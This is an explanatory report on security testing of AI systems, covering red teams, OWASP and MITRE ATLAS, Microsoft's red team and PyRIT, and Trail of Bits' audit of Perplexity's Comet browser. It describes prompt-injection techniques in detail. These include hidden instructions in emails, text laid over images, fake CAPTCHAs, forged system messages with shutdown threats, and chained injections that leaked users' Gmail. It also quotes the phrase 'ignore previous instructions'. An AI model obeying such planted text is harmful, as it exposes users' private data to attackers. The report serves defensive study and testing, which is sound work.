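# Managed security services for AI systems: red teams, risk assessments and monitoring centres

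## The security services companies already buy, and what AI systems change

Managed security services are security work that a company pays an outside firm to do. The main ones are penetration tests, red team exercises, risk assessments and round-the-clock monitoring. Since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, companies have added large language models (LLMs), which produce text by predicting it piece by piece, to customer service, office software and programming tools. Security firms now sell versions of their older services for these systems. Some of this is ordinary security work under a new label, and some is new because LLMs fail in ways that ordinary software doesn't.

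### The established services

A penetration test is an authorised attempt, within an agreed scope and time, to find and exploit weaknesses in a system. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) runs a scheme called CHECK for firms that test government systems and critical infrastructure. The NCSC's *CHECK penetration testing* compares the work to a medical check-up.

A penetration test requires a fair amount of work from the client. In its *Assured CHECK Scheme Buyer's Guide* (2024), the NCSC tells clients to hand over their security procedures, a description of the architecture such as a network map, and a current vulnerability assessment if they have one. They should also warn the testers of anything that might get in the way, such as a system that nobody may touch during office hours. Before the test starts, they create test accounts and name staff whom the lead tester can reach throughout.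 The testers look for weaknesses, try to exploit them, and then remove whatever they left on the system, which the client should verify. The client then receives a report. In *What Should a Penetration Testing Report Include?*, JUMPSEC, which sells these tests, lists the contents as scope, method, detailed findings with evidence, risk ratings and recommendations. The report describes the system as it stood at the time of the test, so a company that wants to know about a later version has to buy another test.

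A red team imitates a real attacker pursuing a goal, such as reaching the payment system, to test whether the defences hold and whether the defenders notice and respond. According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025), the name comes from a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for its own forces and red for the enemy, and the US National Security Agency (NSA) brought the idea to computer security in the 1980s. A modern exercise may combine technical attacks with phishing of staff and attempts to walk into the building. The client supplies the objectives, the limits and the legal permission, and usually doesn't tell most of its own defenders about the exercise. The results it receives cover its people as well as its systems. For STAR-FS, a scheme for such exercises at UK financial firms, the Bank of England asks testers,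 in its *STAR-FS Penetration Test Report Specification* (2024), to comment on how well the firm detected and responded to the attack, and whether that was better or worse than expected for a firm of its type. The exercise has an end date but tends to run longer than a penetration test.

In a risk assessment, consultants judge what could go wrong, how likely that is and how much harm it would do. They work from a list of the client's systems, its policies and its past incidents, and from interviews with the people who run the systems, without attacking anything. The usual product is a risk register, a list in which each risk has a rating, an owner and a planned response. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains how a company can feed its technology risk registers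 into one risk profile for the whole enterprise, so that senior leaders see those risks in the context of the business. The assessment is done once, and the register stays useful only while somebody keeps it current.

A security operations centre (SOC) is the staff and tools that continuously watch an organisation's systems for attacks and respond to them. Laptops, servers, login systems and networks send out records of their activity, called telemetry. Software searches these records for suspicious patterns and raises alerts, and analysts work out which are false positives, set off by harmless activity. Doing this day and night is expensive, so many companies buy managed detection and response (MDR), in which an outside firm's SOC watches the client's systems, investigates alerts and helps contain attacks. The client hands over its data feeds and often some power to act, such as cutting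 an infected laptop off the network. According to *What is AI detection and response (AIDR)?*, a page by Expel, which sells MDR, the analysts can watch only what the underlying tools cover. This limit matters once a client installs AI.

### The parts of an AI agent

Suppose a retailer puts an AI agent in charge of its customer-service mailbox. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as sending email or running code. NIST, NSA and CISA, in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), describe the typical build as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding", the software that equips it with tools. (CISA is the US cybersecurity agency. US agencies now write "super intelligence", or SI, where they used to write "artificial intelligence".)

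A customer emails a retailer to ask where a parcel is. The scaffolding assembles a prompt from the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model, set before any user speaks to it), the email, a few passages found by a search of the retailer's help documents, and notes from the customer's earlier messages. The model may then request a tool to look up an order number. The scaffolding runs that query under the agent's own database account, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again. The model writes an answer, and another tool sends it.

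Much of this is ordinary software, which an ordinary penetration tester would know how to test. The AI Exchange run by the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes free security guidance, covers agents and document search layer by layer in *AI security testing*. For the retailer, the work divides roughly as follows.

| Part | In the example | What ordinary security work covers | What it leaves open |
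| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model | The LLM, usually rented from a supplier | Very little | Whether crafted text can steer it |
| System prompt | "Help customers with their own orders only" | Who can edit it | Whether the model keeps to it under attack |
| Retrieved documents | Help pages and old support tickets in a searchable index | File readers, the search interface, who may read which document | Instructions that an attacker plants in a document |
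| Memory | Notes from earlier conversations | Storage and access rights | False notes that an attacker gets the agent to save |
| Tools | Order lookup, refunds, outgoing email | Permission checks on each call, classic flaws in the tool's code | Whether the model will misuse a tool that works as designed |
| Credentials | The agent's database account and email login | Theft and storage of keys, excess permissions | How much access is safe for a program that strangers can steer |
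| Hosting | Servers, network gateway, logs | Nearly all of it | Whether the agent can alter its own logs |

Testers can check much of the third column without involving the model. For the order lookup, OWASP AI Exchange recommends sending forged requests straight to the gateway that controls access. If the gateway returns another customer's order, adding a rule to the system prompt doesn't fix the problem, because the rule can't be relied on to stop an attacker who can add text to the prompt. For the documents, testers query the index under different customers' logins. The index fails the test if it returns a passage the customer has no right to see, even if the model then doesn't use it.

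The last column introduces the AI red team, which attacks an AI system, including the model, its data, its tools and the software around it. According to OWASP's *AI Red Teaming*, a conventional red team tests whether an attacker can get in, while an AI red team tests whether an attacker can get the system to act against its own constraints. Instead of scanning a server for open ports, its members write prompts, hide instructions in documents, and wear down a model's refusals over a long conversation.

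The two kinds of work are less separate than that contrast suggests. The AI Exchange, which belongs to the same foundation, tells testers to combine them, because the server that offers an agent its tools may well have a conventional security flaw. Majumdar and colleagues criticise current AI red teaming for looking mostly at the model and neglecting the product around it and the people who use it. They also think that firms could structure and automate much of the testing now called AI red teaming.

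### How a language model differs from other software

Prompt injection is text that someone places where an AI system will read it, and that the system obeys as if it were an instruction from its user or owner. The term dates from 2022. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C gives the example of an employer that uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve them for interview. Anyone with an email address can try this on the retailer's agent. A complaint about a late parcel might end with an instruction, in white text on a white background, to look up the last hundred customers and email their addresses to an outside account.

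David C, a technical director at the NCSC, wrote the piece in December 2025 because security professionals kept mistaking prompt injection for SQL injection, which they already knew. In an SQL injection, an attacker types commands in SQL, the database query language, into a web form and the database runs them. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the visitor's text separate from the command so that it can never become one. An LLM has no such separation. It receives instructions and data in one stream of tokens (words and fragments of words) and only predicts the next token. Developers can mark some of the stream as data, or train the model to give priority to the real instructions, but these measures only make an attack harder and don't create a boundary. David C suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", after an older class of flaw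 in which an attacker gets a privileged program to use its privileges on the attacker's behalf.

He assumes that the attack will sometimes work. An injection can do at most what an outsider could do with direct access to the agent's tools, so the designer should limit those tools with ordinary code. He repeats a rule of thumb that while a model is processing someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. The retailer's lookup tool would then return only the orders of the customer who is writing, whatever the model asked for. Filters for phrases like "ignore previous instructions" do little, because an attacker can keep rewording the phrase, and he warns buyers about any product whose seller claims it can "stop" prompt injection. He also wants operators to log tool use and perhaps the model's full input and output, because attackers usually have to refine an attack and their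 failed tool calls may be the first sign a monitoring team can see.

Another difference is that the same input can give different outputs, since most AI systems pick each token partly by chance. Ordinary software has intermittent bugs too, but they are the exception. A few failed attempts are therefore weak evidence that an attack doesn't work on an AI system. OWASP AI Exchange recommends running each attack several times, with the model version, prompts, tools and permissions of the live system, and reporting how often it succeeded instead of a single pass or fail. Suppose an injection works once in a hundred attempts, each independent of the others. A tester who tries it ten times has about a 10% chance of seeing it work, and needs about 300 tries for a 95% chance. An attacker with a script can send a thousand emails and expect ten successes. A model that refuses on the first turn of a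 conversation may also comply by the tenth, so a clean result on single messages is poor evidence about long exchanges.

Repair is also harder. A developer can fix an SQL injection vulnerability by rewriting the query, but nobody can edit a model that way. More training or a new filter makes one attack and similar ones less likely to succeed, but other wordings may still get through. Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at NIST, has proved that no finite set of guardrails, the rules and filters that keep a model from doing what its developer has ruled out, is robust against every adversarial prompt. The weakness is therefore not limited to current products. The proof, which NIST announced in June 2026, builds on Kurt Gödel's 1931 work on the limits of what one can prove within a system built on a finite number of rules.

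The proof shows that a successful prompt exists, but not how to find it or how long the search would take, which is most of what matters to a retailer. Vassilev aims to make new exploits cost more to find than attackers can afford, through constant red teaming, continuous updates to the guardrails, and preparation to limit the damage and recover quickly. Companies that sell security by subscription have a commercial interest in this theorem, but the case for repeated testing doesn't depend on it, since David C had reached much the same view from the way the models work. Many flaws in AI products can still be fixed permanently, for example by adding a missing permission check to the order lookup.

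A retailer that rents its model from a supplier can rewrite the system prompt and take tools away, but it usually can't retrain the model or look inside it. If the supplier swaps in a new version, earlier test results no longer describe the system in use. A penetration tester who works for the retailer has permission to attack the retailer's systems, but not the supplier's. Companies that rent cloud servers have had a version of this problem for years, so AI differs only in degree, but the parties have not yet settled who does what. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which reports on a May 2026 meeting of more than 400 people from government, industry and academia, lists the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users among the things that still need clarifying.

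### MITRE ATLAS and the OWASP lists

Buyers need a list of attacks on AI to check a seller's claim to cover them. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, has long kept ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. MITRE ATLAS is the counterpart for AI systems. It sorts attacks into tactics (what the attacker wants at that stage) and techniques (how the attacker gets it), and includes mitigations and case studies. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* counted 16 tactics, 84 techniques and 42 case studies in the November 2025 edition.

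Those numbers are already out of date. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) reported in May that MITRE had moved to monthly releases of ATLAS. A project with companies including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorganChase had by then helped to develop more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, with threats to agents and LLMs as a main concern. Users can now filter techniques by maturity, to tell established threats from emerging ones. The project also produced code that replays a prompt injection against a company chatbot, so that defenders can practise. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) also list AI-focused and AI-enabled techniques among the October additions to ATT&CK, its older catalogue.

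Thoughtworks, in *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), recommends the catalogue to software teams for threat modelling (working out in advance who might attack a system and how). Expel suggests using it to test vendors, arguing that one that can't map its coverage to ATLAS probably hasn't built detection for AI threats. That seems right, but passing the test doesn't show that a vendor's detection works, since a vendor can put an ATLAS label on a detection rule that never fires.

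OWASP's lists are much shorter. OWASP (2026) published the current edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications at the start of August. SC Media, in *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, gives the order:

1. Prompt injection.
2. Sensitive information disclosure: the agent tells one customer another's address.
3. Excessive agency: the agent has more tools, permissions or freedom than its job needs.
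4. Supply chain risks: a flaw comes in with somebody else's model, data or code.
5. Data and model poisoning: an attacker tampers with what the model learns from, or with the model.
6. Unbounded consumption: someone runs up the computing bill or stalls the service.
7. Misinformation: the model gives false answers and people rely on them.
8. Hidden context exposure: an attacker reads back the system prompt or other text that users shouldn't see.
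9. Vector and embedding weaknesses: flaws in the kind of index that stores documents for retrieval.
10. Improper output handling: other software trusts the model's output and, say, runs code that it contains.

The list keeps the ten categories of the 2025 edition but changes the ranking of eight, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*. Excessive agency rose to third as developers gave models more tools to act with. The eighth entry, formerly "system prompt leakage", now covers any hidden text.

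For this edition, OWASP (2026) compared its experts' opinions with thousands of real incidents and found that the two sometimes disagree. Prompt injection still ranks first despite relatively few recorded incidents, as Infosecurity Magazine reported in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Victims may not notice or report injections, and practitioners may also be overrating the risk. Michael Bargury of Zenity, a security company that supports the project, thinks expert opinion and the incident data agree most clearly on excessive agency. Excessive agency would be a sensible and cheap place for the retailer to start, since reducing it mostly means taking tools away from the AI system.

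OWASP released a separate list for agents, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, in December 2025. In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here*, Palo Alto Networks summarises its scope as tools, identities, supply chains and memory. The LLM list cross-references both the agent list and ATLAS. NIST (2026) has a more academic draft taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, with a focus on agents, which is open for comment until December 18.

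### Security for AI, and AI for security

"AI penetration testing" can mean testing an AI system or using an AI system to test an ordinary website. An "AI SOC" is often a monitoring centre whose analysts use AI, and it may not watch any AI systems. The clearest vocabulary for this is in the preliminary draft of NIST's Cyber AI Profile, which separates three areas, Secure (protecting AI systems), Defend (using AI for cyber defence) and Thwart (resisting attacks that people carry out with AI). Protecting the retailer's agent falls under Secure. AI that handles a customer's first contact is one of NIST's own examples, as Inside Privacy notes in *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*. Using software to sort a SOC's alerts falls under Defend, and training staff to doubt a phone call in the finance director's cloned voice falls under Thwart.

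NIST draws Secure, Defend and Thwart as overlapping circles, and commercial services often cover more than one. Expel defines AI detection and response (AIDR) by "what you're watching for, not what's doing the watching". A service therefore doesn't qualify just because it uses AI (Defend), although Expel's own SOC does use it. But the category includes both criminals who write phishing emails with AI (Thwart) and misbehaving agents and prompt injection (Secure). A client could buy an AIDR service that greatly improves its protection against phishing but leaves the agent in its mailbox unmonitored. Expel advises buyers to ask which specific threats a service detects and who responds when an alert fires.

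## Microsoft's AI red team and its tests of 100 products

Microsoft has published the fullest public account of how an AI red team works. It set up the team in 2018 to look for ordinary security flaws and for ways to fool older machine-learning models. From 2021 to October 2024, the team ran more than 80 operations on more than 100 generative AI products, including bare models and complete applications. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) describe the method and draw eight lessons from it. They are writing about their employer's products, and they chose the five case studies themselves. They don't say how many operations found something serious or how many of the flaws Microsoft fixed, so the paper is better evidence of what such a team does than of how well it works.

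### How the team describes a finding

The team describes every finding under the same five headings. The *system* is the whole product under test. The *actor* is the person the team imitates, who may be a scammer or an ordinary user who means no harm. *Tactics, techniques and procedures* are the stages of the attack, the methods used at each stage and the exact steps needed to reproduce the attack. The team takes the names of tactics and techniques from MITRE's ATT&CK and ATLAS where it can. The *weakness* is the flaw that let the attack work, and the *impact* is the harm that follows.

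One of the case studies concerns an application that processes users' videos with generative AI:

| Heading | The video application |
| --- | --- |
| System | A generative AI application that accepts video files |
| Actor | A malicious user |
| Tactics and techniques | Reconnaissance by scanning; initial access through the part open to the public; privilege escalation through a software flaw |
| Procedure | Scan the services the application uses, craft a malicious video playlist file, upload it, and watch the replies for details of internal resources |
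| Weakness | An outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video-processing program, open to server-side request forgery |
| Impact | The attacker gains privileges that a user shouldn't have |

In a server-side request forgery, an attacker gets a server to fetch something from an internal network that the attacker can't reach directly. The application's developers updated FFmpeg and moved it to an isolated environment with no access to network resources. The red team only identifies the risk, and the product team has to find the remedy.

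This attack did not involve the AI model, and a tester who only typed prompts would have missed it. The headings suit a flaw like this one, which can be exploited every time, better than they suit prompt injection, because there is no heading for how often the procedure succeeds.

### Simple attacks on whole systems

The paper's first lesson is to understand what the system can do and where people will use it. The team starts from a possible harm and works back to the attacks that could cause it. There is little point in attacking a small model with instructions written in Base64, a way of encoding data as plain characters, if the model can't read it. The larger models in Microsoft's Phi-3 series were generally better at following instructions, which may also make them easier to jailbreak, that is, to get past their safety training. The same model can do far more damage when it summarises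 patient records than when it helps somebody write a novel.

The best-known lesson is that "you don't have to compute gradients to break an AI system". Much academic research on attacking AI uses gradients, which are calculated from a model's internals and show how to change an input to get the output the attacker wants. Calculating them takes a lot of computing power and usually full access to the model, which users of most commercial systems don't have. The team found that basic techniques often work just as well, and sometimes better. In one operation, a model that accepts both images and text usually refused typed requests for help with illegal activities, but often complied when the team wrote the instructions on top of an image.

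Another operation chained several simple steps. The team used prompt injections in a language that is scarce in training data to learn the names of the system's internal functions. The team then planted a second injection in content the system would read, which got the system to write a script that called those functions. Running the script sent out users' private data. Team members wrote all the injections by hand.

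Bullwinkel and colleagues also cite a study of 100 web pages that may have slipped past an AI phishing detector. The attackers used tricks such as cropping or stretching a company's logo. All this is good evidence that simple attacks often work, but it doesn't show that they find every weakness, since the team reports no trial of the two approaches on the same systems. A buyer with a limited budget should still probably pay for the simple attacks first, because real attackers are more likely to use them.

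The FFmpeg case also supports the lesson that language models amplify old security risks as well as adding new ones. So does an attack in which outside researchers reconstructed encrypted replies from GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot using the lengths of their tokens. Only a more secure way of sending the data could stop that attack. The main new risk is the planted instruction, which the team has used in various operations to change a model's behaviour and extract private data. The team assumes, much as David C at the NCSC does, that a model that reads untrusted text may output anything, including any private information it has been given.

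### What benchmarks miss and people catch

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of test prompts with a scoring rule. Benchmarks make it easy to compare models, but they can only measure harms that somebody has already defined, so the team treats red teaming as a different activity. For one new model, it tested whether a scammer could automate phone fraud. Team members wrote a prompt that told the model nobody would be harmed and described some persuasion tactics. They then connected the model to speech-to-text and text-to-speech software, creating an automated scammer that could hold a spoken conversation. The experiment showed that somebody could build such a system, but it did not measure how many people the system would fool. Once a red team has identified a harm like this, other researchers can design a benchmark to measure it.

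Another lesson is that harms such as bias and offensive content are common but hard to measure. Users can encounter them without attacking the system. To test an image generator for gender bias, the team wrote prompts that didn't specify gender, such as one about a secretary talking to a boss, then generated 50 images from each prompt and labelled the people by hand. Whether a set of images is harmful depends on a policy that someone has to write, whereas a stolen password is plainly a security failure.

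The team insists that red teaming still needs people. A language model can judge whether a reply contains hate speech, but it is less reliable on medicine, cybersecurity or chemical weapons, so the team has had to ask specialists. People also have to judge how a chatbot should answer someone who is grieving or talks of self-harm, and the team is writing guidelines for such tests with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine. The need for people is less clear when testing in different languages. Phi-3.5 had its safety training only in English, yet its refusals carried over surprisingly well to Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. The team doesn't assume that this holds for languages with less training data.

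Automation now outperforms people on some tasks. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) cites a study of 214,271 attack attempts by 1,674 participants on 30 challenges, in which automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. Some of that gap may come from differences between the people who automate and those who don't. The challenges also had set goals, whereas much of the work that Microsoft's team reserves for people is deciding what to test and whether the result is bad. The case for using people is much weaker for carrying out attacks than for making those decisions.

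The final lesson is that the work of securing AI systems will never be complete. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a theoretical result that if a model has any chance of producing an output, some sufficiently long prompt will elicit it. The realistic aim, which Vassilev at NIST shares, is to make an attack cost more than it is worth. Microsoft put Phi-3 through several rounds of attack and repair. The team hopes that prompt injection will be contained like the buffer overflow, a memory flaw that was widespread in software in the early 2000s and that developers have since largely contained, though not eliminated.

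### What PyRIT does

The remaining lesson is that automation can help a team cover more of the risks, and Microsoft's tool for this is PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Tool. It began in 2022 as a set of one-off scripts, as Microsoft (2024) recalled when it released the tool to the public that February. Suppose a tester wants to find out whether the retailer's customer-service agent will reveal another customer's address. Going by the description of the components in Microsoft's documentation, a run would go roughly like this:

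1. The tester sets the objective and picks some opening prompts, either from PyRIT's datasets or from their own.
2. An attack module determines how to use them. Some attacks send a single message. Others, such as Crescendo, begin with harmless questions and move towards the objective over several turns.
3. Converters change the form of each prompt. They can translate it, rephrase it, encode it, turn it into a Word document or lay it over an image, and the tester can stack several of them.
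4. PyRIT sends the result to a target. This is usually the model or application under test, but for a planted injection the first target may be the storage where the agent will later find the document.
5. A scorer judges what came back. It may check something simple, such as whether a filter blocked the prompt, or ask another language model whether the attack achieved its objective.
6. In a multi-turn attack, the module uses the score and the earlier messages, which PyRIT keeps in a database, to prepare the next prompt. The loop ends when the attack succeeds or reaches its limit.

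The scorer is PyRIT's weakest part. *PyRIT Assess*, a review by the consultancy Rubinlake, notes that Microsoft's own documentation warns of false positives and tells users to review results before acting on them. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* adds that the company's researchers found significant "validity gaps" in common red-teaming metrics and in the use of one AI system to judge another. Agents make scoring harder. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that an agent can answer politely while leaking data through a tool call. Testers can have PyRIT score the tool calls instead of the text, and they should do so for the retailer.

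PyRIT began as the team's own toolkit and is now close to a product. Version 1.0 came out in July 2026, and Microsoft's *PyRIT* page listed version 1.2.1 by December. It has a command-line scanner, a browser interface for human-led tests, and a Python framework for building new attacks. Microsoft (2025) also built PyRIT into the AI Red Teaming Agent in Foundry, its platform for developing AI applications, and extended that service from models to agents in November 2025. Foundry customers can run some of the red team's attacks without hiring anybody, but they still need someone who can choose sensible objectives and interpret the results.

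Microsoft says the team ran more than 100 operations in 2025, one and a half times as many as in 2024. The team's newer research subjects include attacks that plant false memories in an AI agent and ways to detect backdoors in models that anyone can download.

Microsoft now also wants developers to do some of the testing themselves. Its *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (2026) introduces RAMPART, a free framework built on PyRIT. When a red team finds a flaw, the product's engineers write it up as an automated test that runs again whenever they change the code. The test checks what the agent wrote, which tools it used and what happened as a result. Engineers can run a test many times and set a pass mark. In Microsoft's example, an action must be safe in at least 80% of runs.

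### How many tries are enough

Whether 80% is a sensible pass mark depends on the harm and on the number of runs. If an injection succeeds 2% of the time and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. That is about 18% for 10 tries and 87% for 100, so a tester who stops after 10 will probably miss the flaw.

Now suppose a tester makes 100 tries and none succeeds. The true success rate could still be above zero. To find the 95% upper bound, the tester looks for the rate *p* at which 100 straight failures would happen only 5% of the time:

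(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.03.

An attack that works about 3% of the time could still fail 100 times in a row. The upper bound on an attack's success rate is about 3 divided by the number of clean tries, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean tries.

By the same arithmetic, a pass mark of 80% can be lenient. If the retailer's agent leaks an address in 20% of runs, it has about a 68% chance of passing a ten-run test, since it may fail twice and still pass. An agent that leaks in 2% of runs will almost always pass. Such leniency might be acceptable if the failure is answering a question that the agent should have referred to a colleague. To protect customers' addresses, the retailer should instead rely on a permission check in the order lookup.

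Real tries are not independent, and this can matter more than their number. Many applications run their models with little randomness, so the same prompt gives nearly the same reply each time. If the 2% average comes from one wording in fifty that always works and forty-nine that never do, a tester who picks one wording at random and repeats it 100 times has a 2% chance of finding the flaw, rather than the 87% expected from independent tries. If the tester instead tries ten wordings ten times each and every try fails, the 100 tries provide only as much information as ten, and the upper bound is about 26%.

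Tries can affect one another in other ways. Within a conversation, the model processes its earlier refusals along with the next prompt, and an agent with a memory may retain information between conversations. A filter may block an account after several suspicious messages, or the supplier may update the model halfway through the test. Attackers also learn from their failures, so their hundredth try is likely to be better than their first. The bound also covers only attacks like the ones the tester made. A hundred harmless replies to Base64 prompts don't show the retailer whether an attack using white text in an attached PDF would work. A client should therefore ask how many different attacks a success rate is based on, and how often the testers repeated each one.

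### What happens to the findings

A careful test is of little use if the organisation ignores the result. For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China who do red teaming for generative AI or work closely with it. They included technology company staff, university researchers, and testers at outside firms. Their average age was 26, only two were women, and more than half had less than a year of red teaming experience.

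Eleven interviewees said that red teaming began only after the software had been built, and four said it sometimes began just before release. A serious finding at that stage means delay and expense. One tester recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise his boss hinted that they should let the blue team, the defenders, win. Another worked on weather-forecasting software, where his team paused the sensors that fed the AI system and generated false news of disasters. The leadership at first thought the fake disasters might be useful for social media promotion, but later became furious and ordered the team to stop. The flaw was in the system's architecture, and the defenders had no way to fix it.

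Other organisations do act on findings, but only as far as a regulator requires. One expert who tested a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would produce them. An engineer at an online shop said of AI safety that the company wouldn't be the least compliant, but "we'll aim to be the second least". Such testing comes close to what critics call "security theater", a charge that *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) also records. In a better example, a team that tested a therapy chatbot arranged for a human counsellor to follow up when a test user showed signs of distress.

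Some red teams also miss flaws. One interviewee said that testers who know how the developers trained a model tend to look for flaws along the same lines, so they try attacks that the developers have already defended against. Another interviewee's manager told him to use his imagination and skip any attack documented online, on the assumption that the engineers would have fixed it. Microsoft is enthusiastic about automation, and eleven of 15 red teamers in the study also had high hopes for automated tools, but they didn't rely on the ones they had, which they described as inaccurate or unsuited to their work.

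Seventeen interviews can't show how common any of this is, and the lists of banned terms reflect Chinese regulation. But the timing problem also occurs outside China. Microsoft says it built its new tools partly because, by the time a red team finds a design mistake, the system is largely built and the developers have to return to the design stage. Ren and colleagues recommend involving red teams throughout development, when fixing a problem means redoing less work.

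### In-house and hired teams

Early involvement is the clearest advantage of an in-house team. In a review before the release of Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends email and manages calendars, Microsoft's red team helped identify the agent's main risks, including prompt injection. Microsoft says the developers' tests showed "a higher degree of resistance" to these risks but gives no figures. The developers also made the agent ask for approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user has already given permission. An in-house team can also review each new version and apply lessons from one product to the next. A hired team could do some of this under a long contract, but most engagements end with a report.

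Gillespie and colleagues, who work at Microsoft Research, note that staff red teamers usually have secure jobs but may be unable to refuse a request, and that confidentiality agreements may stop them from raising concerns in public. They may also have little training in the languages, law or history that some tests require. A hired firm can supply specialists in these subjects for a few weeks. It doesn't share the developers' assumptions, and it can publish its findings if the client agrees, as the security firm Trail of Bits did after testing Perplexity's Comet browser.

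But a hired team isn't automatically more independent. In the Chinese study, one tester was told to let the defenders win and another was told to stop attacking the weather software, and both worked for outside firms. A firm that hopes for another contract has its own reason to go easy on the client. The buyer can reduce that pressure by agreeing in advance who will receive the findings and who can order repairs, preferably someone other than the manager whose product is due for release.

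Microsoft has one of the most experienced red teams in the industry, but it also uses outside specialists because, it says, many of the most serious failures require expertise that "no single internal team can fully replicate on its own". Over the past year it worked with ten outside firms that have general expertise in AI risk and red teaming, and with eight firms and government institutes that specialise in dangers such as biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* announced in July 2026 a network of outside specialists who can join its tests, along with gifts to 18 university labs. The University of Washington received $25,000 with no conditions attached, according to *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI* (Pistorius, 2026).

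The retailer, by contrast, has no AI red team and no prospect of needing one full-time. It could hire outsiders to look for flaws before launch and after major changes, and have its own engineers turn each finding into a test that runs whenever they change the agent. To write those tests, the engineers need the exact steps and success rate of each attack from the outsiders' report, but they don't need to know how to invent attacks themselves.

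## Trail of Bits' test of Perplexity's Comet browser

Perplexity, an AI search company, launched a web browser called Comet on 9 July 2025, according to TechIntelPro's *LayerX Pioneers Enterprise Security for Perplexity's Comet AI Browser* (2025). Comet has an AI assistant in a sidebar that can read the open page, search the browsing history and operate the browser much as a person would. People tend to stay logged in to their email, bank and work accounts, so the assistant can access them. Before the launch, Perplexity hired the security consultancy Trail of Bits to test these AI features.

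Trail of Bits tested Comet in April 2025 and published its account, *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet*, in February 2026. The testers used four prompt injection techniques to build five working exploits. In each, a user asks the assistant to summarise a page that an attacker controls, and the assistant sends the user's Gmail messages to the attacker's server. Trail of Bits doesn't mention testing whether Perplexity's staff would notice an attack, so the work was closer to a penetration test than to a full red team exercise.

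### How the threat model directed the tests

The testers began with a threat model. Trail of Bits calls its method TRAIL (Threat and Risk Analysis Informed Lifecycle) and developed it from a Mozilla procedure that assesses one component at a time. The consultants first agree with the client which components are in scope (Trail of Bits, 2025). They draw a trust boundary wherever a security control separates two components, or should, and group components that share boundaries into trust zones. They then consider which kinds of attacker could use each connection, especially those that cross a boundary, and write threat scenarios that each describe how an attacker could exploit a single connection.

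A "lightweight" engagement ends at about this point. In a comprehensive one, the firm also investigates the scenarios, judges how severe each problem is and how hard it would be to exploit, and proposes a temporary fix and a lasting one. A 2022 review of Linkerd, which manages traffic between the parts of a cloud application, found a dashboard with no access controls, so anyone who discovered its network address could study the system behind it. A tester looking for bugs in the dashboard's code might have missed this, because the code worked as its developers intended.

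The testers divided Comet into two main zones. The user's own machine holds the browser profiles, browsing data and cookies that keep the user logged in, while Perplexity's servers host the chat and agent sessions. The assistant's tools move data between the two. When a user asks for a summary, text from the page reaches the model, which can respond by telling the browser to open another page. The browser opens it with the user's cookies. An attacker who writes the first page can therefore influence a program that acts with the user's logins, without finding a bug in the browser's code. The testers needed only to get the assistant to open a private page and send the contents somewhere else, and they concentrated on that.

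Two zones are too coarse to separate one website from another. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) uses four: the chat, the outside servers that run the model, each website the user visits, and the wider internet. The article doesn't name the browsers it covers, so it isn't evidence about Comet, but its analysis fits the Comet exploits well. In those exploits, the attacker's text enters the chat, private data from a logged-in site is added to the chat, and a web request sends the data out, so blocking any one of these steps would stop the theft.

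### Why the four techniques worked

The simplest technique was to put instructions on the page about how to summarise it. The user had asked for a summary, so these instructions looked like part of the task. In one exploit, the page appeared to be split across several addresses, and the assistant had to collect and combine the pieces. One address redirected to Gmail, so the assistant collected the user's email as if it were part of the article and sent it to the attacker's server with the rest. Comet let the page define the task and, even when only summarising, had access to every site where the user was logged in.

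The testers also presented their instructions as a security measure. They built a fake CAPTCHA, the kind of check that websites use to keep out bots, which required the assistant to copy text from an address that again led to Gmail. They added assurances about privacy and threatened a 24-hour lockout. A browser agent can't ignore everything a page tells it to do, because it has to press buttons and fill in forms to be useful, but the assistant had no reliable way to distinguish a genuine check from a fake one.

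The testers also wrote text that looked like system instructions. The labels that mark a system message are text, so an attacker can type them. One exploit combined such a message with the page in pieces, and warned the assistant that it might be shut down for poor performance. It worked only because of some accidental spelling mistakes. When the testers corrected them, the assistant recognised the warning as fraudulent and ignored it. Trail of Bits doesn't explain why. If the testers had spelled everything correctly from the start, the exploit would have failed and they might have concluded that Comet could resist this attack, which is a good reason to try many wordings as well as many repetitions.

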